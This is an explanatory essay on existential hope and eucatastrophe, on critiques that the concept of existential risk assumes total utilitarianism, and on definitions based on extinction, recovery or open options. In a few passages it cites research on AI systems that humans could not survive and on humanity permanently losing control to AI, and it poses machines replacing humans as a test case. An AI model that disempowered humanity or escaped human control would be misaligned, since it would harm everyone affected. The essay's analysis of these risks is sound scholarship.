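Events can also raise the expected value of humanity's future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of people escaping a dictatorship that seemed permanent. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, and define it as one that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

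J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" by adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn in a story. In *On Fairy Stories*, he wanted a word for the opposite of tragedy, and used "eucatastrophe" for the "sudden joyous 'turn'" that brings about a happy ending. He thought such a turn was "never to be counted on to recur". Flieger explains, in a guide to the essay also titled *On Fairy Stories*, that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was believable.

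The technical concept is similar, because an event can multiply expected value by a large factor only if it was unlikely beforehand. Suppose a good event S has probability *p*, and humanity's prospects without it are no worse than extinction. The current expected value is then at least *p* times the expected value if S happens, so S can multiply expected value by at most 1/*p*. An event with a 50% chance can at most double expected value, and only an event with a chance of 10% or less can multiply it by ten.

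### Great filters in the past

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think there has probably been at least one existential eucatastrophe already, the origin of life. They add multicellular life and intelligence, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". More generally, they count passing any "great filter", a step that life was very unlikely to get past.

The great filter began as an explanation of why we see no aliens. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argued that our descendants have a reasonable chance of spreading across the galaxy within a million years, and that such a civilisation would visibly change the stars and planets it reached. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to an expanding civilisation, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals that use tools. Because we see no such changes, at least one of the nine steps must be much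 less likely than it seems.

The time a step took on Earth is weak evidence of how unlikely it was. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. In the rare cases where someone opens all five in time, the 1-hour lock takes 0.20 hours on average, and the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take 0.24 hours each. Several very unlikely steps should therefore appear in the fossil record at roughly equal intervals, and Hanson found about five such intervals.

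*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model. It estimates that the transitions would on average take longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead that there may have been no hard steps. On this account, complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once the Earth's environment became suitable, and were then fairly likely to. The paper presents this as a testable alternative to the older model, not a refutation of it. If this account is right, the first animals added little expected value when they appeared, because something like them would probably have evolved anyway.

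That would be worrying, since Hanson's argument implies that the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are. If life got this far easily, the filter probably lies ahead of us, and getting through it would be an unlikely existential eucatastrophe.

A very unlikely step is a eucatastrophe only if it leads to something good. Someone who thinks that wild animals' suffering far outweighs their enjoyment, and that nothing later makes up for it, would call the origin of animals a disaster.

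### Greaves's definition and her possible future cases

Greaves requires the increase in expected value to be "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value of humanity's future, so an event that doubles expected value certainly qualifies. She adds the industrial revolution to the past examples. Her possible future examples are the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI.

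She credits Ord with pointing out that the definition could instead require a gain of "many times" the existing value. If S already has a 50% chance of happening, it can't add more than 100% to that value, so the stricter definition would exclude it however good it was.

Greaves's definition is also hard to apply to the origin of life. She measures the value of humanity's future against humanity's immediate extinction, but humanity did not exist when life began four billion years ago. Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to the expected value of "the planet's future" in this case, which suggests that the baseline is a planet that stays lifeless.

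### Is raising hope different from reducing risk?

Greaves uses a simple model to compare the two aims. There is a good turn of events, S, and the future is much better with S than without it, but even without S it is much better than extinction. Suppose that S leads to a future worth 100, its absence leads to one worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. If S has a 50% chance, the expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

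Expected value rises from 55 to 100 if S happens, a gain of 82%, and falls to 10 if it doesn't, a loss of 82%. With a threshold fraction of 50%, the absence of S is an existential catastrophe, and it is reasonable to call S an existential eucatastrophe. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope.

Greaves points out that this changes when S is very likely or very unlikely.

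| Probability of S | Expected value now | Gain if S happens | Loss if S doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 590% | 31% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | 5% | 90% |

If the probability of S is 95%, S is close to what everyone expects, so it would add very little expected value, but its absence would be an existential catastrophe. If the probability is 5%, S would be an enormous eucatastrophe and its absence only a moderate disappointment.

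Making S one percentage point more likely adds 0.9 units of expected value in every row of the table, so people have no reason to work harder on S just because it counts as a eucatastrophe. Only the description of the work changes. When the probability of S is 5%, the work raises hope, at 95% it reduces risk, and at 50% it does both.

Under this definition, it also makes more sense to aim for higher expected value than to maximise existential hope, because a good event can stop counting as a eucatastrophe as it becomes more likely. Suppose that an event must raise expected value by at least half to count. S then stops qualifying once its probability passes about 63%. Raising that probability from 5% to 95% would greatly improve humanity's prospects, but it would leave no existential hope from S.

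Existential hope looks more like a separate aim from reducing existential risk when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, an 85% chance of an ordinary future worth 10 and a 5% chance of a great future worth 100. The expected value is 13.5. The ordinary future would be a loss of 26%, too little to count as an existential catastrophe. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the ordinary future adds 0.1 to the expected value, while moving one from the ordinary future to the great one adds 0.9. The second change is worth nine times as much, though it doesn't reduce existential risk.

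That result depends on the value we give the great future. Someone who values it at only 12 would say that reaching it adds 32% to expected value, and would put more effort into preventing extinction. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* suggests that the best feasible futures may be far better than a "common-sense utopia". If so, reaching a near-best future could be an existential eucatastrophe.

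One act can also raise both hope and risk. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement of their report imagined a passing alien craft that sends us a message and will soon be too far away to hear our reply. The aliens might destroy the Earth, or they might bring humanity up to their own level of civilisation. Suppose the future is worth 10 if we stay silent, and a reply has a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a future worth 100. Replying raises expected value from 10 to 50, so it is an existential eucatastrophe, even if the aliens then come back and kill everyone. Someone who only wanted to minimise existential risk would stay silent, and so might someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

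Another reader doubted that the new term was useful. The reader argued that if humanity survives, it may spread through space in much the same way whatever anyone does now, which leaves little room for eucatastrophes. The reader also thought that the most important moment will probably be the creation of advanced AI, and that it would be better for people to cooperate in avoiding disaster then than for each group to pursue its own eucatastrophe. Someone replied that concentrating on risks may lead people to tackle each one directly, when it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state". The first reader's argument depends on surviving futures being about equally good, but in the example with three outcomes, one surviving future is worth ten times as much as the other.

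### Events and non-events

In Greaves's model, the absence of S can count as an existential catastrophe, but it may be strange to call that absence an event. If S is the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, it would happen at a particular time and place, but never settling space would not. Greaves therefore thinks one could regard settling space as an existential eucatastrophe without regarding the failure to do so as an existential catastrophe.

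Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet where life could have begun but never did. They say Bostrom's definition measures a civilisation against the best it could ever have become, which turns every missed eucatastrophe into a catastrophe. By that definition, the lifeless planet's billions of years in which nothing happened would be a catastrophe. They find it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur.

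As Greaves notes, an event that makes space settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. For example, a world government might ban space travel and make the ban impossible to repeal. But humanity might also keep putting off the expense of settlement until it no longer has the means. The loss of value could be the same in both cases, but only the ban would count as a catastrophe. Someone working from a list of catastrophes to prevent could easily miss the second case, so it helps to list possible eucatastrophes too.

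All this assumes that settling space would be good. People who expect it to spread war or suffering to other planets might reverse the labels.

### Does general preparedness count as seeking hope?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that some people already pursue existential hope by trying to steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes, while others try to prevent particular threats. The announcement of their report suggests, for example, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe, tries to reduce existential risk, and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tries to increase existential hope. It adds that building a safe AI would also increase hope.

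Greaves finds the connection between preparedness and hope "obscure". Preparation might help humanity take a great opportunity or survive a disaster. If mostly further dangers lie ahead, preparing for them is an indirect way of reducing existential risk.

Becoming well prepared would raise expected value enough to be a eucatastrophe itself only if humanity's chances are poor at the moment. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers ahead, and the future after survival would be equally good with or without the preparations, even perfect preparation would raise expected value by only 25%. It could double expected value only if the chance of survival were 50% or lower to begin with. Preparation could do more if it also made the future after survival better, but then hope would come from that improvement as well as from safety.

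Whether there are any eucatastrophes that people can realistically bring about, and at what cost, is a question Greaves leaves open.

### How organisations use the term now

"Existential hope" is now also the name of a programme at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies. Moore (2018) reported on the launch of the programme's website, ExistentialHope.com, which took its name from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper. The site was meant to make good futures more likely by asking people to imagine them clearly. The programme now has a podcast and, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, supports seven fellows a year. A grant notice, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), recommends $485,000 to expand the programme, whose main aim it describes as creating "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology.

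The programme's newsletter now defines existential hope as a belief rather than a probability. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* describes it as the belief that people can create a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. Someone can firmly believe this while thinking that such a future is unlikely, or that it will come gradually, without any single event that greatly raises expected value. The newsletter's examples include removing carbon from the atmosphere and preventing the illnesses of old age. Both could do much good without coming close to doubling the expected value of humanity's whole future.

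The Foresight Institute sometimes keeps the technical meaning. *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability*, its podcast episode with the risk researcher David Manheim, quotes the 2015 definition. The episode's description warns against "locking in the existentially wasteful status quo" as well as catastrophe.

SJ Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses the term in yet another way. A CSER talk announcement describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. According to a Church Times review of Beard's book on the subject, this hope grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion, and differs from cheerful optimism. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms, avoiding annihilation means reducing existential risk, and it would be a eucatastrophe only if humanity had been unlikely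 to survive.

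## The charge that "potential" assumes total utilitarianism

Some critics think that the founders of existential risk research decided for everyone what a good future is when they defined existential risk. "Humanity's potential" sounds like something we could all want to protect, but they say that in practice it means an enormous number of happy beings, many of them no longer human, using advanced technology to fill the galaxy.

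*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021, revised as a book chapter in 2024), sets out the charge in detail. Cremer and Kemp call the dominant way of thinking about existential risk the "techno-utopian approach" and say it has three pillars. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of living beyond the human, for instance as cyborgs or digital minds, is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total wellbeing, so that people matter as "containers" of value. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we may be obliged to do whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

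The three form one argument, in which mature technology could create vast amounts of value, failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe, and so we have an overwhelming duty to prevent the failure. Cremer and Kemp are describing an "ideal type", just as one can talk about capitalism although capitalist countries differ. They don't claim that every writer in the field accepts all of it.

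### A billion good years in the same class as extinction

The critics' best evidence is Bostrom's list of four classes of existential risk, under which a future counts as a success only if it includes technological maturity. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may be an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp ask readers to compare two futures that Bostrom's scheme classes as existential catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war soon kills everybody. In the other, people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress.

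The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote an introduction to existential risks and later turned against the concept, describes such a plateau more fully in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category*. In this scenario, technology advances for ten more years. Medicine cures Alzheimer's, diabetes and heart disease, life expectancy rises to 95, and the population settles at about 8 billion. Then progress stops for good, and life goes on like this for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Most people would be delighted to hear that this would happen.

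Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's view when they write that, for him, anything short of the full exploitation of available matter is a failure. Bostrom calls it an "existential success" if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe runs down. Their main point doesn't depend on the exaggeration, since humanity never reaches maturity in the plateau scenario.

One can also put two things in the same category without thinking them equally bad. A reader in the forum discussion objects that the difference between two futures can be negligible compared with the distance from either to utopia, and still be huge in absolute terms. That is correct, but Bostrom does say that the other classes are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, which gives no weight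 to how bad each catastrophe is. Suppose one policy guarantees Torres's plateau, and another has a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of leading to a splendid future among the stars. If the plateau is an existential catastrophe, maxipok favours the second policy. Bostrom says the rule has no absolute validity, and this looks like a good case for setting it aside.

Before criticising utopianism, Torres questioned the terms of Bostrom's first definition in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015). Torres later compared five definitions and tentatively concluded that the best one depends on the audience: extinction or the collapse of civilisation for the general public, and a significant loss of expected value for academic work. In a comment under Convergence Analysis's post on definitions, Torres describes the target of the harsher criticism that followed as the "radical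 utopianism" and the valuing of "imaginary lives" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk.

The charge mixes up three claims that can be true or false separately: that the definition requires some judgement about what is good, that it requires the total view in particular, and that the usual examples and rankings come from people who reason with something like the total view.

### Does the definition require a judgement about what is good?

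Yes, and Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord all say so. Bostrom compares the concept to "democracy". Nobody needs a political philosophy to see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but for some countries the answer depends on what one thinks democracy is for. (Extinction looks like an easy case too, but even that may involve values. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what that word covers, argues that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value about humans.)

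Cremer and Kemp argue that this creates a problem for Ord's Long Reflection, which is supposed to begin only once humanity is safe. People who haven't yet worked out what their potential is for can't be sure which dangers threaten it, or when they have become safe. They grant that this uncertainty hardly matters for an asteroid, which would remove many options that almost anyone would call good. It does matter when protecting one good future closes off another. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else sees faster progress as the threat. Advising both to keep humanity's options open wouldn't settle whether to slow down.

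Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad, but sure that it wouldn't be good, we have a reason to avoid it. His example is a loss of biodiversity that affects nobody. The argument doesn't extend to the plateau, because many people think a billion comfortable years might well be good. A halt in technology might also prevent the inventions that Bostrom thinks carry most of the existential risk.

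### Does it require the total view?

A definition of catastrophe doesn't tell anybody how to act, so it can't assume all of total utilitarianism. At most it can assume the total view of which outcomes are better. Defenders reply that it doesn't assume even that. "Desirable" in Bostrom's definition and "value" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's are placeholders that readers can fill with different theories.

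The reply has substance because people with quite different theories do fill in what "potential" means. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and the hope of a more just society. Adams cares about the shape and continuity of human history, not only about how well off people are in total or on average. An existential catastrophe would cut that project short. Greaves holds that premature extinction can be enormously bad even if the total view is false, and she allows that a large enough loss of something other than wellbeing could also be an existential catastrophe.

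Torres's later work supports the defenders on this point. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On a "further-loss view", something more is lost because nobody is left afterwards. The total view is one source of further-loss views, but Torres lists several others that don't require adding up anyone's wellbeing. These include the loss of unfinished projects and of humanity's possible cosmic significance. Another comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that without humans the moral universe would lose its foothold in the physical one.

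So the claim that the definition needs the total view fails. The critics could still make a weaker claim, that we have no reason to treat the loss of humanity's potential as a special kind of catastrophe unless we think something is lost beyond the harm to those who suffer or die. Suppose everybody freely decides not to have children, and the last generation lives contentedly. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, as Torres reports, sees nothing bad in it. Narveson is also a total utilitarian of a kind, but counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. So two people who both believe in adding up wellbeing can disagree about whether lost potential matters.

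In response to Ord's appeal to several moral traditions, Cremer and Kemp say that duties to past generations, or the civic virtues, may explain why we should worry about extinction, but not why the distant future should dominate our decisions. That seems right about many of these traditions. But it is an objection to strong longtermism, and someone can use the term "existential catastrophe" without thinking that preventing one outranks everything else.

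Another defence is that the plateau objection applies only to Bostrom. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, concedes many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to Ord's wording. If humanity finished the Long Reflection and decided never to become posthuman or leave the Earth, that would not necessarily destroy its potential, and could be "simply one choice as to how to spend that potential". A forum answer, *How would you define "existential risk?"*, likewise reads Ord as deliberately taking no position on whether staying on Earth forever would be a catastrophe.

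This works for a plateau that people choose after long thought, but in Torres's plateau progress stalls without anyone choosing it. Choice doesn't settle the matter anyway, because Ord counts some futures as existential catastrophes even though people want them. On his definition, whether the plateau is an existential catastrophe depends on the reader's values. That is better than using Bostrom's technological standard to decide, but it leaves Ord with less to say about the case than Torres or Bostrom.

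### Where the examples and rankings come from

The claim about origins is largely true. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of the field, Beard and Torres describe its first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and its second as an outgrowth of longtermism. In his best-known ranking, Bostrom put reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four". As Forethought notes, he addressed the argument for this ranking to utilitarians who accept the total view and are neutral about risk.

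Bostrom can work out what total utilitarianism implies without believing it, and he is not even a consequentialist. But the theory still affects which cases are listed as existential catastrophes. Greaves's standard examples of catastrophes without extinction include climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but brings extinction no closer. Suppose the planet could support one billion people instead of ten billion, all living as well as before. On the total view, nine tenths of the value would be lost. Someone who cares about how well people live, or about whether science and music continue, might think little had been lost.

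Other examples depend less on utilitarianism than the critics suggest. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why farming, cities, writing and states should be necessary for humanity to fulfil its potential. Someone who values freedom or equality might not miss these things, but someone who loves literature would miss writing, whether or not they accepted the total view. An example that comes from utilitarians can still persuade others, so each one has to be checked against the values of whoever uses it.

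### Counting lives that may never exist

The placeholder is harder to keep neutral when writers want to show how much is at stake, because they usually do it by counting possible future lives. Bostrom's lowest estimate of what extinction would cost is 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth

10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

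or a hundred million. Bostrom says openly that he is adding up the value of lives, much as the total view does. Adams can agree that extinction would be terrible, but he can't borrow the hundred million, since he isn't counting lives.

By the same arithmetic, Torres's plateau of eight billion people at a time for a billion years, each living 95 years, contains about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. That is eight times the number Bostrom uses to show how bad extinction would be. The plateau looks like a failure only when compared with his larger estimates. The table uses Bostrom's assumption that a normal life lasts a hundred years.

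| Bostrom's estimate of what the future could hold | Lives | Torres's plateau by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people at a time on Earth, for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | Eight times as many |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10<sup>32</sup> | About one part in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Mostly digital minds across the reachable universe | 10<sup>52</sup> | About one part in 10<sup>35</sup> |

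The total view therefore gives someone reason to call the plateau a catastrophe only if they also believe that humanity had a real chance of settling space and that the lives there would have been worth having. Bostrom thinks the larger estimates are the relevant ones. But a writer who quotes only the cautious figure, to avoid sounding like science fiction, can't then list technological stagnation as a comparable disaster.

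Some defenders of longtermism deny that their argument depends on total utilitarianism but still count lives. Belfield says that the argument still works if humanity never leaves the Earth, because there would be trillions of future people "whose interests and dignity matter". Utilitarians do not add up dignity, but Belfield still uses the number of people to impress the reader.

The case for preventing extinction can be made without counting possible future lives. If eight billion people are alive and a policy lowers the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of them in expectation. Torres could accept that calculation, but it covers only catastrophes that kill people. Nobody dies early in the plateau, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe has to appeal to the lives that never happen or to some other missing good. Possible lives are therefore easier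 to leave out in the case of extinction, where people with different values already mostly agree, than in the cases that led Bostrom and Ord to define something broader than extinction.

For this reason Cremer and Kemp see some merit in Bostrom's openness. Readers who dislike his assumptions about the value of lives can find and reject them, but they can't do that if they are told only that some event would destroy "most of humanity's potential". Cremer and Kemp would go further and study the risk of extinction separately from its ethics. A smaller remedy is for anyone who gives a figure for the stakes to name the theory of value they used to calculate it.

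## Definitions meant to need few value judgements: extinction, recovery and open options

People who disagree about what is good can each state their values before they call something an existential catastrophe, or they can look for a definition that works whatever their values are. With a shared definition, a Catholic, a total utilitarian and a believer in ideal goods could agree that an event was an existential catastrophe even if they disagreed about how bad it was.

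Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose own definition relies on value, both suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. She mentions that it might make existential risk easier to discuss with scientists who discourage openly evaluative language, and that it might suit discussions between people with different values.

The main candidates are extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the loss of later people's options. Four cases show how they differ:

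- Painless extinction: everyone dies in their sleep next year.
- Permanent dictatorship: a human regime with advanced technology rules the world, and nobody can ever overthrow it.
- Stable plateau: as in Torres's scenario, progress stops for good, but people live comfortably for a billion years.
- Flourishing successors: conscious machines gradually and peacefully take the place of biological humans, and go on to have splendid lives.

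### Human survival

Whether humanity has gone extinct seems to be a question of fact. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe 29 directions for technical research that might help humanity survive advanced AI. They focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They contrast this with the goal of building AI that provably benefits all of humanity. Researchers with that goal would first have to decide what benefits humanity, although people's preferences are vague, changeable and often in conflict.

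Critch and Krueger also use human survival to separate safe from unsafe systems, calling an unstoppable AI system "misaligned" only if humans could not survive its deployment. A system that kept everyone alive under permanent tyranny would therefore not be misaligned in their sense. They accept that a different criterion might make sense for other purposes.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that "existential risk" be "primarily understood" as the risk of extinction. They know that philosophers use the term more broadly, but they found that people on both sides of the AI debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably and mostly mean extinction.

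Their evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The report on power-seeking AI, which they list as giving no definition, did define existential catastrophe in its 2022 version, in terms of lost value rather than extinction. The risk of extinction also already has a clear name, "extinction risk". If "existential risk" came to mean the same thing, writers would need a new term for the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" ought to refer to something's existence, but she points out that this is a reason to rename the broader concept, not to drop it.

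The simplest definition by extinction is "the extinction of the human species". Like Bostrom, Greaves adds "premature" and allows for descendants who belong to another species, but she also requires them to be sentient. She refers to Earth-originating life rather than "life on Earth" because people might move to other planets, and rather than "life anywhere" because the survival of unrelated aliens wouldn't make our extinction any less of a catastrophe. Her resulting definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

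These changes are sensible, but they bring value judgements back in. Calling extinction premature requires some idea of how long humanity should have lasted. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, so even a civilisation of contented farmers that lasted a billion years could end prematurely. He notes that Lenman thinks it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon, but Lenman would presumably stop counting extinction as too soon much earlier than Bostrom would. *Democratising Risk* cites work denying that humanity has a natural lifespan.

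A fixed date avoids this problem. Critch and Krueger ask about the next century, and we can check whether humans still exist in 2120 without a theory of value. But extinction in 2121 wouldn't count, though few people would think it less bad.

The choice of which successors count as survivors is harder to avoid. Bostrom uses "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and unconscious machines might be capable of all that. If they replaced humanity, intelligent life from Earth would survive, but intelligent and *sentient* life would not. (Bostrom still counts this as an existential catastrophe, as a flawed realisation.) Greaves includes sentience because she thinks humans matter partly for their high capacity for wellbeing. In a footnote, she goes on to judge the outcome by how well its inhabitants live. Unconscious machines might create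 large numbers of happy beings of some other kind, she says, and then their takeover need not be an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, would rather study *Homo sapiens*, because researchers can observe the existing species and ask its members what future they want. Under that definition, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by flourishing successors counts as extinction. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained. They suspect the answer makes little difference to most current safety research.

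The definition of extinction may also depend on consent. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could die out willingly even if it could have survived, and say that readers who care about this should often take "human extinction" to mean "involuntary human extinction". Bostrom counts all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, even where some theories of value would call it relatively benign. Whether to include "involuntary" in the definition depends on whether one thinks humanity may freely choose to die out or has a duty to continue.

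### Collapse without recovery

A permanent dictatorship is the standard counterexample to defining existential risk as the risk of extinction. One response is to ask instead whether humanity could ever recover. This test is meant to cover both a permanent return to foraging and what Ord, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls "a world in chains".

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) base their classification on whether humanity can recover. They count extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity as existential outcomes. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries is not existential if societies can eventually rebuild.

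For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery requires only the capacities needed for "a viable human civilizational future", not today's institutions or technology. They set no universal threshold, and leave researchers to specify for each study which functions matter and how much restoration is enough. Suppose a nuclear war destroys industry for good, and the survivors' descendants live in literate farming villages with a rich religious life. Some people would say that civilisation had recovered, while others would say that a world without antibiotics, in which many children die, had not recovered at all. They could agree on every fact about the villages and still disagree about whether the future was viable.

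It is also hard to know that a loss is permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, a low chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible, and failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. To show that it is impossible, we would need to know what is preventing it. Bostrom suggests that a crucial resource might be gone, the human gene pool might have degenerated, or people might have discovered an easy way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation and be unable to forget it.

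Bostrom also describes a case that a definition by recovery handles badly, in which civilisation collapses, recovers and collapses again, over and over. Since it recovers every time, no single collapse is existential, yet humanity never gets any further. He thinks such a pattern becomes less likely the longer it has to last. For example, if each cycle has a 10% chance of being the last, because humanity either breaks through to maturity or dies out, the chance that the pattern survives 20 cycles is

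0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12%,

and the chance that it survives 50 is about 0.5%.

Whether the permanent dictatorship counts depends on what we expect to recover. The regime may have excellent factories, hospitals and universities, so in that sense civilisation has not collapsed. Sienicki and Sienicki's category of disempowerment fits better, because it requires humanity to lose all meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. But they are mainly concerned with people losing control to AI systems, and a human dictator is still part of humanity. They represent human agency by a number between 0 and 1, and acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. They also accept that calling such a loss existential involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. By a demanding standard, most people in history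 had no influence over the course of civilisation to lose.

The stable plateau is not an existential catastrophe under this definition, because nothing has collapsed. It counts as one only if we compare it with what humanity could have achieved, as Bostrom does.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as existential, even if flourishing successors replace it, because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species. They say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

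### Keeping options open

Bostrom's argument for leaving later generations to decide what is valuable suggests another definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes most of the options later people could have chosen. People with very different hopes for the future can all want their descendants to have a choice.

Humanity can keep its options open while continuing to develop. Bostrom compares it to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it will stay where it is for longer but crash when the fuel runs out, so it would do better to burn fuel faster and reach space. Similarly, he wants humanity to keep developing, though the order in which it gains new abilities matters. Extra options would be fatal if they came from a technology that gave many individuals the power to destroy civilisation before anyone could stop them.

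In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a society that would be in a good position to choose. He defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". It is like a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. The Long Reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia could look like.

In his writing on how to prepare for AI far more capable than humans, MacAskill contrasts his approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias now look horrible. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argues that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in mistakes that nobody can see yet. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for instance on whether to speed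 up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. His provisional list of equivalents for a whole society includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible. Viatopia is a goal, but one could easily use it to define an existential catastrophe as anything that would permanently prevent humanity from reaching such a state.

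Even this modest goal is not neutral. A society of monks might regard material abundance as a temptation rather than a primary good. Cremer and Kemp also point out in *Democratising Risk* that people who talk about option value presumably mean morally valuable options, since the option of bringing back slavery is not worth protecting. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that people can't easily overturn its institutions. That seems wise, but it closes some options to protect others, and somebody has to decide which ones to protect.

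Counting the options doesn't avoid value judgements. Suppose humanity could end up with one religion everywhere, with many cultures on Earth, or with many cultures among the stars. A permanent ban on space travel removes one of these three futures, and so does a permanent guarantee of religious freedom. But if we count each of a thousand possible routes through the galaxy as a separate future, the ban removes 1,000 futures out of 1,002, while the guarantee still removes only one. We could give more weight to the futures that matter more, but that would require a theory of value. If we also weighted each future by its probability, we would be close to expected value again.

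Finally, we have to decide whose options count. Under the permanent dictatorship, billions of people have almost no say in the future, while the dictator may have more choice than anyone in history. The flourishing successors may have far more options than humans did, but no humans are left to share them. If a generation freely decides to be the last, it is choosing one of its options, but that choice rules out all the others.

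| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Extinction | Collapse without recovery | Loss of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes, if premature | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship | No | Only if recovery includes freedom | Yes, unless the rulers' options are enough |
| Stable plateau | No | No | Yes, if nobody can restart progress |
| Flourishing successors | Yes for *Homo sapiens*, no for intelligent, sentient life | Depends on whether human civilisation continues in theirs | No, if the successors' options count |

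Painless extinction is the only case on which all three definitions give the same answer.

### Studying the risks apart from the ethics

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject into three. Scientists would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more or less likely. "Extinction ethics" would cover whether human extinction is good or bad, and why. "Existential ethics" would cover what is good or bad about different forms of society, and therefore which futures short of extinction should count as existential catastrophes. The 2021 version suggests that it may be easier to start with dystopias that most theories of value reject than to agree on what humanity's potential is.

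On this plan, a virologist could estimate the chance that an engineered disease kills everyone without any view on the value of unborn people. It would also prevent the common confusion of existential catastrophe with extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media keep reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

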